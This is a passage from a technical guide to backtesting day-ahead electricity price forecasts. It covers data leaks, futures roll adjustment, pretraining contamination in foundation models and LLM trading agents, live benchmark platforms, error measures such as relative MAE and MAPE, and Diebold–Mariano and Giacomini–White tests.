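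Suppose deviations from the normal daily price pattern fade steadily, with a correlation of 0.95 from one hour to the next. Forecasting each hour from the previous hour's price gives an RMSE of 0.31 times the standard deviation of those deviations. Forecasting all 24 hours from the last price of the day before gives 0.80 times. Leaking the previous hour's price into the forecast therefore makes the RMSE look 61% lower, even if the rest of the test is in time order.

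### Trading at the price that produced the signal

Futures exchanges publish a settlement price for each contract after the main trading session. Many backtests calculate a signal from this price and assume that the trader bought or sold at the same price, which is no longer available by the time the trader knows the signal.

Trading at the settlement price that produced the signal creates no false profit on a pure random walk, but settlement prices in thinly traded contracts contain temporary errors. Suppose the underlying price follows a random walk whose daily changes have a standard deviation of 1 euro, and each settlement price has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 euros. A positive error raises today's settlement price but not tomorrow's, so a rise is slightly more likely to be followed by a fall than by another rise. In a backtest, a rule that sells after a rise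 and buys after a fall, at the same settlement price that produced the signal, has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1. If the backtest makes the same trades at the next day's settlement price, the expected profit is zero.

The backtest should use the first price at which the trader could have acted after the signal, or calculate the signal from a price shortly before the close, as a live trader could.

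### Futures prices joined across contracts

Futures contracts expire, so a long price history has to join many of them. At each join, or roll, the old and new contracts usually have different prices. If the old one costs 80 dollars and the new one 84, the joined series jumps by 4 dollars that no trader earned. Back-adjustment removes the jump by changing all earlier prices. Difference adjustment adds 4 dollars to each of them, and ratio adjustment multiplies each by 84/80, or 1.05.

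In *Machine Learning in Commodity Futures*, Guida (2025) uses ratio adjustment for 41 futures, including eight energy contracts. Every roll rescales the whole earlier history, so the adjusted price for a day in 2019 depends on rolls in 2023. Whether this matters depends on the signal. In the table, an oil future once rose from 40 to 42 dollars, and later rolls lowered its adjusted history by 30 dollars under difference adjustment or by half under ratio adjustment.

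| Series | Price | Change in dollars | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract as traded | 40 to 42 | 2 | 5 |
| Difference adjustment | 10 to 12 | 2 | 20 |
| Ratio adjustment | 20 to 21 | 1 | 5 |

Later rolls do not affect percentage returns on a ratio-adjusted series or dollar changes on a difference-adjusted one. With either method, they also do not change the signals from a rule that buys when the price is above its 50-day average, because each roll shifts or rescales the price and the average together.

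Adjusting past prices for later contract rolls does change other signals, including percentage returns after difference adjustment, dollar stop-losses after ratio adjustment and any rule based on the price level, such as buying oil below 50 dollars. A model that uses the adjusted level as an input therefore has information about future price gaps between contracts. These signals need either the prices of the individual contracts or a joined series rebuilt at each forecast origin from the rolls up to that date. Comparisons of near and distant contracts also need unadjusted prices, because the two joined series have different adjustments.

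### Checks for leaks in the preparation

Kaufman and colleagues recommend a "learn-predict separation". For a price model, the simplest way to enforce this is to write all the data preparation as a single function that receives only the information available at one forecast origin, and to run it separately for every training and test row. The following checks can find leaks in code that isn't written this way.

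1. **Cut off the data.** Calculate all features from the full file, then again from a copy that ends on an earlier date. Every feature up to that date should be identical in both. Niyogi (2023), in *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, shows how a wavelet decomposition of Indian rainfall fails this check, because adding one year changes the components for earlier years. The comparison must include the last row before the cut, the only one in which a centred three-day average would differ. Repeat it for many dates, and fix the random seed if the method adds noise.
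2. **Cut by publication time.** For auction data, remove everything published after gate closure, then try to calculate the features for the next delivery day. A feature that needs another price from the same auction will come out empty. A cut by delivery date misses this leak, because it keeps both hours.
3. **Change the future.** Double all prices after a chosen date and rerun the entire test. No forecast made before that date should change. This check also covers input selection and tuning. Like the first check, it cannot detect revised figures, since both runs use the same revised history.
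4. **Replace the price with a random walk.** Run the full procedure on several simulated series. If it regularly beats a forecast of no change, the code has a leak.
5. **Delay the inputs.** Shift every input back by one more period. On the random walk, this reduces the centred average's success rate from 75% to 50%. A sudden collapse on real data is a reason to inspect the inputs, but a genuine short-lived signal would also fade.

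## Can a pretrained model be tested fairly on past prices?

A time series foundation model is a forecasting model pretrained on many series and applied to new ones with little or no fitting. To forecast tomorrow's power prices, an analyst gives it recent prices, called the context, and the model returns a forecast without changing its parameters. *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) ran a walk-forward test that gave each model the latest 2,048 hourly values, about 85 days, for each forecast.

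Walk-forward testing controls only the data a pretrained model receives as context for each forecast. The developer estimated the model's parameters beforehand, possibly on data from after the test dates. Testing a model on 2022 prices after pretraining it on data up to 2024 therefore has the same flaw as cross-validation, and the developer may not have disclosed the training data.

This problem is pretraining contamination, the presence of test data, or closely related data, in a pretrained model's training set. It takes three forms:

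- **Direct contamination:** the training set contains the test series itself.
- **Indirect contamination:** the training set contains related series from the same dates. A model tested on Belgian power prices may have trained on Dutch prices or gas futures for the same weeks.
- **Knowledge of past events:** a language model has trained on text that describes what happened after the simulated date.

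### Test series in the training data

Developers collect training data from the same public archives that researchers use for tests. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 models. Of the 401 datasets it identified, only 6% had never been used to train any model. Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that served as unseen test data for Chronos and TimesFM. Ranking the four models on that dataset would therefore be unfair.

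Comparing dataset names is an unreliable way to find overlaps between pretraining and test data, because archives rename and rescale their files. One well-known electricity consumption dataset appears as "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014", "Electricity" and "ECL" in different collections.

Meyer and colleagues also describe a benchmark in which Amazon's Chronos model had a percentage error of 4.9 on a Spanish energy dataset, against 8.1 for the best conventional model. Chronos had been trained on that dataset, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to skill.

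Aksu and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect. They compared Moirai, a Salesforce model whose training data included a small part of their test data, with the same architecture trained on a collection without the overlap. According to Meyer and colleagues' summary, the contaminated version's percentage error was lower by an average of 4 points for the small model, 13 for the medium-sized one and 34 for the large one. The two training collections also differed in other ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole gap.

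### The July 2026 electricity benchmark

Pan and Ezzat tested four foundation models on two sets of electricity prices. The older set comes from the price track of GEFCom2014, a public forecasting contest, and could easily be in pretraining data. They compiled the newer set from the data service GridStatus, with 2025 as the test year, to reduce the overlap with that data.

Each model ran first with past prices only, then with outside inputs as well. For 2025, these inputs included demand, solar output and fuel prices. The contest score is a weighted average over 12 tasks, each a forecast of one day's 24 prices. Higher scores are better, and the contest's own benchmark scores 0%. For 2025, the table gives the mean absolute error (MAE), so lower is better.

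| Model | Contest score, past prices only | Contest score, with outside inputs | 2025 MAE, past prices only | 2025 MAE, with outside inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos 2 | 61.2% | 62.8% | 4.698 | 4.105 |
| TabPFN-TS | −9.0% | 62.8% | 5.320 | 4.521 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 56.7% | 60.0% | 4.972 | 4.982 |
| TOTO 1.0 | 63.5% | 62.3% | 4.960 | 4.935 |

The strongest conventional model on the 2025 data was CING-LEAR, a regression that Ezzat helped develop for day-ahead power prices. Its MAE was 4.202, slightly above that of Chronos 2 with outside inputs. Averaging the two forecasts reduced the MAE to 3.922, the lowest in the study.

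TOTO, from the software-monitoring company Datadog, had the most noticeable change in rank. Using only past prices, it had the best contest score of the eight foundation-model versions. On the 2025 data it came sixth, by average rank on three error measures. Contamination could explain this, because the contest prices have been public for more than a decade and Datadog has not disclosed which dates its private training data cover. Pan and Ezzat name differences in market conditions and in the data as other possible causes.

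Their figures suggest two more explanations for TOTO's fall in the ranking. TOTO led the contest by only 0.7 percentage points, over 12 forecast days, so luck could have decided the order. The outside inputs also account for most of the fall, because they reduced the 2025 error of Chronos 2 by 13% and that of TabPFN-TS by 15%, but TOTO's by less than 1%. Among the four versions that used only past prices, TOTO fell just one place, from first to second.

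TabPFN-TS is a rough control because its developers pretrained it on synthetic series, which contain no real prices. With outside inputs, it matched Chronos 2 on the contest data but had a 10% higher error in 2025. If contamination had given Chronos 2 a large advantage on the contest data, its lead would probably have been larger there than in 2025. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence against a large contamination effect.

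Some of the 2025 data may also have been in TOTO's training data. Pan and Ezzat argue that TOTO's technical documentation predates the test year. The document they cite is from 2024, but the paper they cite for TOTO 1.0 itself is from 2025, so Datadog could have added training data in between.

### Measuring the effect of related series

Meyer and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on indirect contamination, using the stock market crash of early 2020. They trained two versions of a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most foundation models, on 484 series, including seven stock indices such as the DAX and the Nikkei 225. The index data ended in December 2019 for one version and continued through 2020 for the other. Both versions then forecast the American S&P 500 index for 2020, which neither had in its training data.

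Up to 1 May 2020, the version with the later data had an average MAE of 190 index points, against 217 for the other. It did better in eight of ten training runs with different random starting values, and its error was about 12% lower on average. For the rest of the test period, the two averages were almost equal, at 108.7 and 108.3. The advantage appeared only during the crash that all the indices shared. The overlapping data made up less than 1% of the training observations.

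The ten runs show how much the result depends on random starting values, but all cover one crash and one index. A commercial model trained on millions of series might pick up such patterns more easily, as Meyer and colleagues expect, or the few relevant series might have less influence among so many others.

### The rain-gauge study

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, looked for the effect of direct contamination in a released model. They used daily rainfall records from the United States because some are in Chronos's published training files and other, similar records are not.

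Yang and colleagues compared 299 stretches of 576 days from gauges in Chronos's training data with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not, all from 2010 to 2014. Chronos received the first 512 days of each stretch and forecast the remaining 64. The usual error measures could not distinguish the two groups, because about 73% of days are dry and the model's central forecast was zero on most days whether or not it had trained on the gauge. Yang and colleagues instead used cross-entropy, a score that falls as the model assigns more probability to the values that occurred.

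Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. Five versions of other models also did worse on those gauges, which their published training data do not list, so rainfall there was probably harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that training on a gauge gave Chronos an advantage of at most about 5%, or up to 5.7% when they allowed for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms. A separate comparison with the other models gave a limit of 5.8%. However, the study could have reliably detected only a true advantage of 11.5% or more, so it is less sensitive than these limits suggest.

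In a second experiment, the researchers added copies of rainfall records to a small training set and continued training several models on it. They then counted how many times a model had to process a record before its forecasts for that record improved more than its forecasts for records it had never trained on. Near-duplicates closely resemble a record but don't match it exactly, and blends mix it with another record.

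| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | no effect | no effect |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 | no effect | no effect |
| TimesFM 1.0 and 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | no effect | 10, but not at higher counts |
| Moirai, small | no effect | no effect | no effect |

"No effect" means the tests detected none at up to 320 exposures. The lowest exposure count in this run was 10. A second run checked the models after every pass through the data and detected exact copies after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos model and 9 in TimesFM 1.0.

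Yang and colleagues estimate that each day of these rainfall records appeared, unmixed with other series, in only about 1.2 of Chronos's original training samples. This is consistent with the small effect in their first experiment.

### Why neither result settles the matter for electricity

The 12% from the stock market and the 5% to 6% from the rain gauges measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. In the stock market experiment, only one of the two models had related series from the test dates. In the rainfall study, Chronos had related data for both groups of gauges, including records from neighbouring gauges and a reanalysis of the weather on the same days. The limit therefore applies only to the extra benefit of training on the exact record. A model could gain a good deal from related series and almost nothing more from the test series. The percentages also refer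 to different scores, so they should not be subtracted or ranked.

The findings on Moirai are harder to reconcile. Aksu and colleagues measured a large gain from contamination, while Yang and colleagues found none after 320 exposures. Model size may partly explain this. The rainfall experiment used only the small version of Moirai because the large one did not train stably, and the small version had also gained the least in the earlier comparison.

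Contamination could be more harmful for electricity prices than for rainfall. The 2022 crisis raised power prices across Europe for months, and neighbouring countries often have the same price because their auctions are linked. A training set with gas prices and a few national power prices from 2022 would contain much of the shape of any other European power price series for that year.

Price datasets are also much smaller than the rainfall archive. Chronos's training procedure chose among 28 datasets with equal probability, whatever their size, so the model processed each value in a small dataset more often. The rainfall dataset has about 235 million values, 895 times as many as the roughly 263,000 in five hourly price series covering six years. If such a price dataset were one of the 28, each hour would appear unmixed in roughly a thousand training samples, compared with 1.2 for each rainfall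 value. Most of those samples would start at different hours, so a particular stretch of 576 hours would appear identically only once or twice. Nobody has measured whether the count for each hour or the count for each identical stretch matters. Yang and colleagues considered testing a public electricity dataset, but could not reproduce the version in Chronos's training data.

### Language models and past news

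Some trading systems, known as agents, use a language model to read news and choose trades. The model's training text often includes both the news and later articles about how prices reacted. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes how a model can learn both that a company announced a loan and that its share price then rose sharply. The same could happen with energy. A model trained in 2024 has probably processed many articles about the record European gas price of August 2022. If a backtest gives it a June 2022 headline about lower Russian gas flows and it buys gas futures, that trade is not evidence of forecasting skill.

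The available measurements come from shares and economic data. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports that language models reproduced exact index levels and economic figures from before their training cutoff (the date their training data end) but none from after it. In another study, a model that read company earnings calls from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk. A third, *Profit Mirage*, found that the Sharpe ratios of trading agents fell by 51% to 62% after the cutoff. Part of that fall may come from a change in the market between the two periods.

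Knowledge from pretraining does not always raise a model's score. The survey also cites a case in which general knowledge of a company interfered with a model's performance more than knowledge of later events helped it.

Researchers often overlook the problem. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading agents tested in simulated or live markets and found reports of a time-ordered data split for only 50 of them. Even with a correct split, the language model may have learned about the test period in training.

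The simplest safeguard is to tell the model to ignore events after the forecast date. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) does this in its standard prompt, but only as a baseline for testing stronger measures. The instruction does not remove anything from the model's parameters, and an analyst cannot check that the model has followed it.

### Testing on later data

The most direct remedy is to test only on data from after the training cutoff. When comparing several models, Meyer and colleagues require every test observation to be later than all the models' training data. This also prevents indirect contamination, since no training series overlaps the test period. If a developer does not disclose the cutoff, the analyst can start the test at the model's release date.

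Testing a pretrained model only on prices from after its release makes the test short, and the test has to start again whenever a newer model is added. Amazon published Chronos 2 in October 2025, so a test that began then would have had less than three months of 2025 prices. It also wouldn't show how the model performs in a crisis like that of 2022.

Comparing errors before and after the cutoff can also mislead because the later period may be easier or harder to forecast. In the rainfall study, recent records were easier to forecast than older ones, and the difference was about twice the size of the effect that Yang and colleagues were looking for. A partial solution is to run a conventional model over both periods, re-estimated in the usual walk-forward way. Suppose the foundation model's error is 0.80 times the conventional model's before the cutoff and 0.95 times after it. A general change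 in difficulty should affect both models, so the foundation model's smaller advantage is a warning sign of contamination, but not proof, because the new conditions may suit the conventional model better.

### Training only up to a date, or hiding the date

Another approach is to train a separate model for each test year, using only data available by then. The survey of trading agents cites ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT-Instruct, language models trained in this way (unrelated to Amazon's Chronos). Each model is tested on data later than its training data, as in a walk-forward test, so the tests can include old crises. But this requires a new pretraining run for every year, and the models for early years have less data to learn from. The results also apply only to those models, which may be weaker than the one a trader intends to use.

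Hiding names and dates takes relatively little work and limits what a pretrained model can recall about past prices. According to *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), the BlindTrade test removes company names and stock symbols, and KTD-Fin also masks dates. Power prices are difficult to disguise because a model needs the weekday, season and public holidays to forecast demand, and these narrow down the date. The price level can also reveal the date, since German prices stayed above 400 euros for weeks only in 2022. Removing all these clues also removes information that a trader would legitimately have, so a worse score does not show how much of the original result came from contamination.

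### Live platforms

A live platform collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, which rules out all three forms of contamination. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes one that Meyer and colleagues run for 186 series of electricity prices, demand and generation. In each round, the platform provides recent values, accepts forecasts during a short registration period and scores them once the real values arrive.

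The paper's results, however, come from a backtest on 2025, not live forecasts. The team ran it to fill the platform with initial data and admitted each foundation model only from its release date. Chronos 2 came first but had taken part in 1,488 rounds, compared with about 5,090 for several older models, and the uncertainty ranges of the leading models overlapped. To limit such problems on the live platform, TS-Arena now ranks a model only after four weeks of results.

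TS-Arena is also a poor guide to bidding. Its models receive no weather forecasts or other outside inputs, and registration for its day-ahead price challenges opens at 14:00 UTC or later, hours after the European auction closes. *Energy-Arena* (Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform whose deadlines match the market's, such as noon on the day before delivery. Participants may use any data available by the deadline, including private data, so a better score may come from better inputs instead of a better model.

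*EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes a platform that runs every model itself at 11:30 on data saved at that moment, and locks the forecasts before the auction closes at noon. In its first 32 days, from 2 October 2026, outside inputs reduced Chronos 2's price error by 34%. With past values only, Chronos 2's price error was 0.35 times that of repeating the price from a week earlier, while the original TOTO's was 0.56 times. TOTO's larger error on new prices is consistent with its lower place in the 2025 benchmark, but it does not show that TOTO had trained on the 2014 contest data.

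Thirty-two autumn days are too few to separate the leading models, and they leave winter untested. Genov and colleagues therefore publish uncertainty ranges and did not rank a model that joined on 28 October. Live records will become more useful as they grow, but they can never show how a current model would have forecast the prices of 2022. Live contests for trading agents cannot test current agents on past prices either.

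## How do the test period, the reference forecast and the error measure change the ranking?

Two analysts can run careful walk-forward tests of the same models and disagree about which is best because they scored different years, compared the models with different reference forecasts, or weighted large misses differently. For day-ahead power prices, common practice on these choices comes largely from *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, which Lago, Marcjasz, De Schutter and Weron published in its final form in 2021.

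### The 2021 benchmark

Lago and colleagues began with a literature full of conflicting results. Researchers who proposed statistical methods found that they beat simple machine learning, while those who proposed machine learning found that it beat simple statistical methods. In about five years, researchers had published 28 papers on deep learning for power prices and more than 100 on hybrid methods, which chain several algorithms together. Many of these papers tested a new method on a few days or weeks of data from a single market. In one, the rival neural networks had a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 2 on the estimation data and 20 on the test data. This gap is a clear sign of overfitting, so beating those networks was weak evidence for the new method.

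A popular test design used four weeks, one from each season. Lago and colleagues object that an author can pick weeks that suit the new method, and that even randomly chosen weeks may miss rare events, such as several power plants being under maintenance at once. They recommend a test period of at least a year.

The paper's benchmark covers five markets, with six years of hourly prices and two forecast series, such as demand and wind output, for each. The test period is the last 104 weeks, a whole number of weeks so that every weekday appears equally often.

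The study compared two types of model and re-estimated both every day. LEAR is a regression that uses LASSO to select from 247 inputs. It was fitted on windows of 8 weeks, 12 weeks, three years and four years, and the four forecasts were averaged. The other model is a neural network with two hidden layers. An automatic search chose its settings on data from before the test, and they stayed fixed during the test. The search was run four times with different random starting values, and the forecasts of the four resulting networks were averaged.

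The table gives the relative MAE of the two averages, which is each one's MAE divided by the MAE of a forecast that repeats the price from a week earlier.

| Market | Test period | LEAR average | Neural network average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord Pool | Dec 2016 – Dec 2018 | 0.420 | 0.407 |
| PJM (Chicago area) | Dec 2016 – Dec 2018 | 0.476 | 0.452 |
| Belgium | Jan 2015 – Dec 2016 | 0.604 | 0.578 |
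| France | Jan 2015 – Dec 2016 | 0.543 | 0.527 |
| Germany | Jan 2016 – Dec 2017 | 0.433 | 0.374 |

The neural network average was significantly better than every other model in every market, except in Nord Pool, where its lead over the LEAR average was not statistically significant. But it took 8 to 20 minutes to re-estimate, compared with 20 to 25 seconds for the LEAR average. Lago and colleagues therefore suggest that a new model should beat either the network or, with similar computing time, LEAR.

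The individual networks were less dependable. In Nord Pool, their relative MAE ranged from 0.414 to 0.512 depending only on the search run, while the four LEAR versions all fell between 0.472 and 0.482. Running the search only once could therefore have ranked the network either first or last.

### What later studies kept and changed

Koechlin and colleagues kept the daily re-estimation, the relative MAE and a full test year, 2024. They note that earlier studies of supply and demand curves rarely followed these practices, and that none published after 2021 compared its price forecasts with the benchmark's open models. Their results also support testing in several markets, because forecasting the curves was competitive with forecasting the price directly in Italy and France but clearly worse in Germany.

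Other studies changed the error measures or the reference forecast. *Benchmarking Pre-Trained Time Series Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) covers five countries over a full year but measures accuracy with the MAE, the RMSE and a percentage error. *Electricity Price Forecasting* keeps a two-year test period but uses a different reference forecast, which repeats the previous day's price from Tuesday to Friday and the price from a week earlier on the other days.

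The benchmark does not measure what a forecast is worth to its user. According to *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022), there is no standard way to do so, in energy or in forecasting generally. Lago and colleagues wanted prices recent enough to reflect the growth of wind and solar power, but all five test periods end before 2019, so the network's lead was measured only on prices from before the price crisis.

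### The relative MAE

The relative MAE puts errors from different markets on a common scale:

$$\text{relative MAE} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - \hat{p}_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - \hat{p}^{\,\text{ref}}_i|}$$

Here *p* is the price, *p̂* is the model's forecast and *p̂*<sup>ref</sup> is the reference forecast for the same hour. A value below 1 means the model beat the reference.

Both sums cover the same test period. An older measure, the mean absolute scaled error, usually divides by the reference's error in the estimation window instead. Suppose the reference is off by 10 euros in a calm estimation window and by 60 in the crisis year that follows. A model that is off by 50 that year beats the reference, but its scaled error is 5. Models with different estimation windows would also have different denominators, so their scores would not be comparable.

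Dividing each hour's error by the reference's error in that hour causes another problem, because the ratio becomes enormous whenever the reference is almost exactly right. The relative MAE avoids this by adding up each forecast's absolute errors before dividing.

Within one test period, the choice of reference forecast cannot change the ranking, because every model's error is divided by the same reference error. It does change the relative MAE. A model with an MAE of 5 euros has a relative MAE of 0.50 if the reference has an MAE of 10 euros, and 0.63 if the reference has an MAE of 8 euros. Published values are comparable only if the studies used the same reference.

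### Why percentage errors fail

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual price:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|p_i - \hat{p}_i|}{|p_i|}$$

If the price is 0.50 euros and the forecast is 5.50, the error is 5 euros, or 1,000% of the price. If the price is 100 euros and the forecast is 50, the error is ten times as large in euros but only 50% of the price. The percentage error is undefined when the price is zero.

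German prices are often close to zero or negative. In the 2021 benchmark, the German MAPE was 94% for the neural network average and 122% for the LEAR average. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a forecast of zero for every period always has a MAPE of 100%, so forecasting a German price of zero in every hour would have beaten the LEAR average and six of the eight individual models on MAPE. In Belgium, the LEAR average had a lower MAPE than the network average (21% against 25%), although the network average had the lower MAE.

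The symmetric percentage error divides the absolute error by the average of the absolute price and the absolute forecast. This limits the extreme values, but when prices turn negative, the price and the forecast can have opposite signs, and the result is then always exactly 200%. A forecast of 1 euro for a price of −1 euro therefore scores as badly as a forecast of 100 euros for a price of −100 euros.

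### A calm year and a crisis year

When a test covers very different years, the models' ranking can depend on how the analyst combines the yearly results. For example, two models might be tested over two years of equal length, with errors measured in euros per megawatt-hour.

| | Calm year | Crisis year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE of the reference | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| MAE of model A | 7 | 50 | 28.5 |
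| MAE of model B | 8 | 45 | 26.5 |
| Relative MAE of model A | 0.700 | 0.833 | 0.767 (average) |
| Relative MAE of model B | 0.800 | 0.750 | 0.775 (average) |

Model B has the lower pooled error, 26.5 euros against 28.5, because its error is 5 euros lower than Model A's in the crisis and only 1 euro higher in the calm year. But when the relative errors for each year are averaged, Model A has the lower result, 0.767 against 0.775, because dividing by 60 shrinks the crisis difference.

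The reference does affect the ranking here. Model A has the lower average of yearly ratios only if the reference's error in the crisis year is more than five times its error in the calm year. If the analyst switches to a reference that errs by 12 euros in the calm year and 40 in the crisis year, the averages become 0.917 for A and 0.896 for B, so B ranks first even though neither model's forecasts have changed.

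A geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two yearly ratios, avoids this. The reference's errors cancel when the analyst compares A with B, so A wins with any reference. Hewamalage and colleagues cite work that recommends the geometric mean for this kind of ratio.

Both rankings are valid. A company that trades the same volume every day and loses money in proportion to its forecast error should prefer A if it expects mostly calm years, and B if it expects as many crisis years as calm ones. Reporting results for each year, rather than only a single average, lets readers apply their own expectations.

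Commercial forecasts show the same pattern. In *Evaluation of Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasts for Multi-Market Optimization*, Heikkilä (2026) compared anonymised forecasts of Finnish prices from several providers. In the year to September 2025, Forecast 4 had a lower MAE than Forecast 3 (15.1 against 15.8 euros), but Forecast 3 had the lower MAE on the quarter of days with the widest price range (30.6 against 32.0 euros). These figures imply that the two would have tied overall if about half the days had been that volatile.

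### Absolute errors, squared errors and the timing of peaks

A miss of 40 euros counts as much as four misses of 10 in the MAE, but as much as sixteen in the RMSE, because the RMSE squares each miss. In Heikkilä's comparison, Forecast 4 had the lowest MAE and Forecast 3 the lowest RMSE. In the French part of the 2021 benchmark, the neural network average had a lower MAE than the LEAR average, 3.87 euros against 3.98, but a higher RMSE, 11.9 against 10.7.

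Lago and colleagues prefer absolute errors because the cost of buying power rises in proportion to its price. However, they fitted the network by minimising absolute errors and LEAR by minimising squared errors, so ranking by MAE favours the network. Hewamalage and colleagues call comparisons unfair when only the proposed model is fitted to the measure used to rank the models. Lago and colleagues say that fitting LEAR to absolute errors would take more computing time and bring little benefit. The network also had the lower RMSE in the other four markets, though only barely in Belgium, so this advantage is unlikely to overturn their main result.

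Some users need neither measure. *Forecast combination under temporal constraints* (2026) explains that forward contracts for a constant supply settle on the average of the day's prices. If a forecast is 10 euros too high for half of the day and 10 too low for the other half, its hourly MAE is 10 euros but its error for that contract is zero.

A battery operator cares more about which hours are cheapest and most expensive. Heikkilä therefore also checked how often the actual price in the period with the highest forecast price was within 10 euros of the day's maximum. From October 2025 to January 2026, this happened on 52% of days for Forecast 1 and 48% for Forecast 4, although Forecast 4's MAE was 4 euros lower.

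In Serafin and Nitka's study, the most accurate forecasts did not earn the most. They also compared improvements in RMSE with improvements in profit per trade and the Sharpe ratio, and found no apparent correlation in Germany. The correlation was more visible in Spain and New England, but only the most accurate methods there improved on the benchmark's economic results.

### Testing whether a difference could be luck

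Even a year-long test can favour the worse model by chance. The Diebold–Mariano test estimates how likely that is. For each day *d*, the analyst calculates how much larger model A's average error was than model B's:

$$\Delta_d = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{h=1}^{24} |p_{d,h} - \hat{p}^{A}_{d,h}| - \frac{1}{24}\sum_{h=1}^{24} |p_{d,h} - \hat{p}^{B}_{d,h}|$$

The test statistic is the mean of these differences, divided by their standard deviation and multiplied by the square root of the number of test days:

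$$\text{DM} = \sqrt{N}\,\frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s_\Delta}$$

If the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in a long test. A value above 1.645 would then occur by chance about 5% of the time, so analysts usually take it as evidence that B's forecasts are better.

The analyst has to group the errors by auction day because the day's 24 hourly forecasts are all made from the same information. If the morning's wind forecast is badly wrong, both models may miss in the same direction all day, and the model that relies more on that forecast will do worse in most hours. The 24 hourly differences between the models' errors are then closer to one independent observation than to 24.

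Suppose model B is better by 0.1 euros on average over 364 days. The hourly differences have a standard deviation of 3 euros, and any two hours of the same day have a correlation of 0.5. Treating all 8,736 hours as independent gives a statistic of 3.1, and a value that high would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. Averaging within days first gives 0.88, which chance would produce almost one time in five. With 96 quarter-hours a day and the same correlation, treating them as independent would inflate the statistic about sevenfold.

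Koechlin and colleagues accept that testing daily errors makes small differences harder to detect. They also run a separate test for each hour of the day, which can show the hours when a model is better. But even if the models are equally good, about one of the 24 tests will look significant at the 5% level by chance.

Consecutive days can be related too, for example when a cold spell lasts a week. To allow for this, the variance estimate in *Electricity Price Forecasting* includes correlations between days up to seven days apart.

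The Giacomini–White test checks whether the analyst could have predicted the difference from information available the day before. It uses a regression:

$$\Delta_d = \phi' X_{d-1} + \varepsilon_d$$

*X* contains a constant and usually earlier values of the difference, φ holds the coefficients, and ε is the unexplained remainder. If *X* contains only the constant, the regression reduces to the Diebold–Mariano comparison of averages.

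Suppose model A's error is 2 euros lower than model B's on calm days and 2 euros higher on turbulent days. If both kinds of day are equally common, the average difference is zero and the Diebold–Mariano test finds no difference in accuracy. But if turbulent days come in runs, yesterday's difference helps predict today's, and the Giacomini–White test can detect this. A trader could use that result to switch between the models, even though neither is better overall.

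*Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* describes the Giacomini–White test as preferable because it generalises the older Diebold–Mariano test. The Giacomini–White test also allows for uncertainty in each model's estimated parameters, so it compares whole forecasting procedures, including the length of the estimation window. This holds only for rolling windows, not expanding ones.

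A price crisis can make the Diebold–Mariano test unreliable, because the test assumes that the average and spread of the differences in forecast error stay stable over time. In the two-year example above, A is better by 1 euro in the calm year and worse by 5 euros in the crisis year. A single test over both years would estimate an average difference that applies to neither year, so the analyst should also test each year separately.

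### What the crisis years represent

German day-ahead prices stayed around 40 euros per megawatt-hour until late 2021, according to *From day-ahead to mid and long-term horizons with econometric electricity price forecasting* (2024). They rose above 800 euros in 2022 and have averaged slightly below 100 since 2023. Tests that end in 2020, cover 2022 or cover 2024 therefore measure performance at different price levels.

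Errors from 2022 can make up a large share of the total error in a longer test. In Serafin and Nitka's German results, 2022 accounts for about 45% of the six-window average's total squared error from 2021 to 2024, though it has a quarter of the days. This share is calculated by squaring the yearly RMSEs in the earlier table.

Shorter tests can be even less representative. *Statistical electricity price forecasting* (2023) re-estimated its models daily for 211 days, from October 2022 to April 2023. The period runs from the crisis to calmer conditions but includes no summer, when solar output affects prices most.

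### The move to 15-minute prices

European day-ahead auctions switched from hourly to 15-minute products on 30 September 2025, for delivery from 1 October (*Restoring Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Energy Markets with Prosumers*, 2026). An hourly backtest can overstate accuracy in the new market. Suppose the four quarter-hours of an evening hour cost 70, 90, 110 and 130 euros. A forecast of 100 matches the hourly average exactly but misses the individual prices by 20 euros on average.

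Heikkilä split the Finnish test at the switch. Forecast 4's MAE was 15.1 euros in the year of hourly prices before the switch and 14.6 in the four months after, which suggests little change. But the share of days on which its predicted peak came within 5% of the day's highest price fell from 49% to 26%. Picking the wrong periods for the day's highest and lowest prices cost an average of 22 euros per megawatt-hour after the switch, up from 14 before. The switch may not be the only cause, because the second period covers mostly winter months.

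By early December 2026, the new auctions had produced only 14 months of prices. A one-year test leaves two months for the first estimation window, which is too short for a model that needs several years of data. An analyst can extend the history by repeating each old hourly price four times, but the model then learns from years in which prices never change within the hour.

Australia changed its settlement period from 30 minutes to five in October 2021. *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026) trains its models only on data from that month onward, which gives it several years of data under the new rules.

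### Choosing where the test begins

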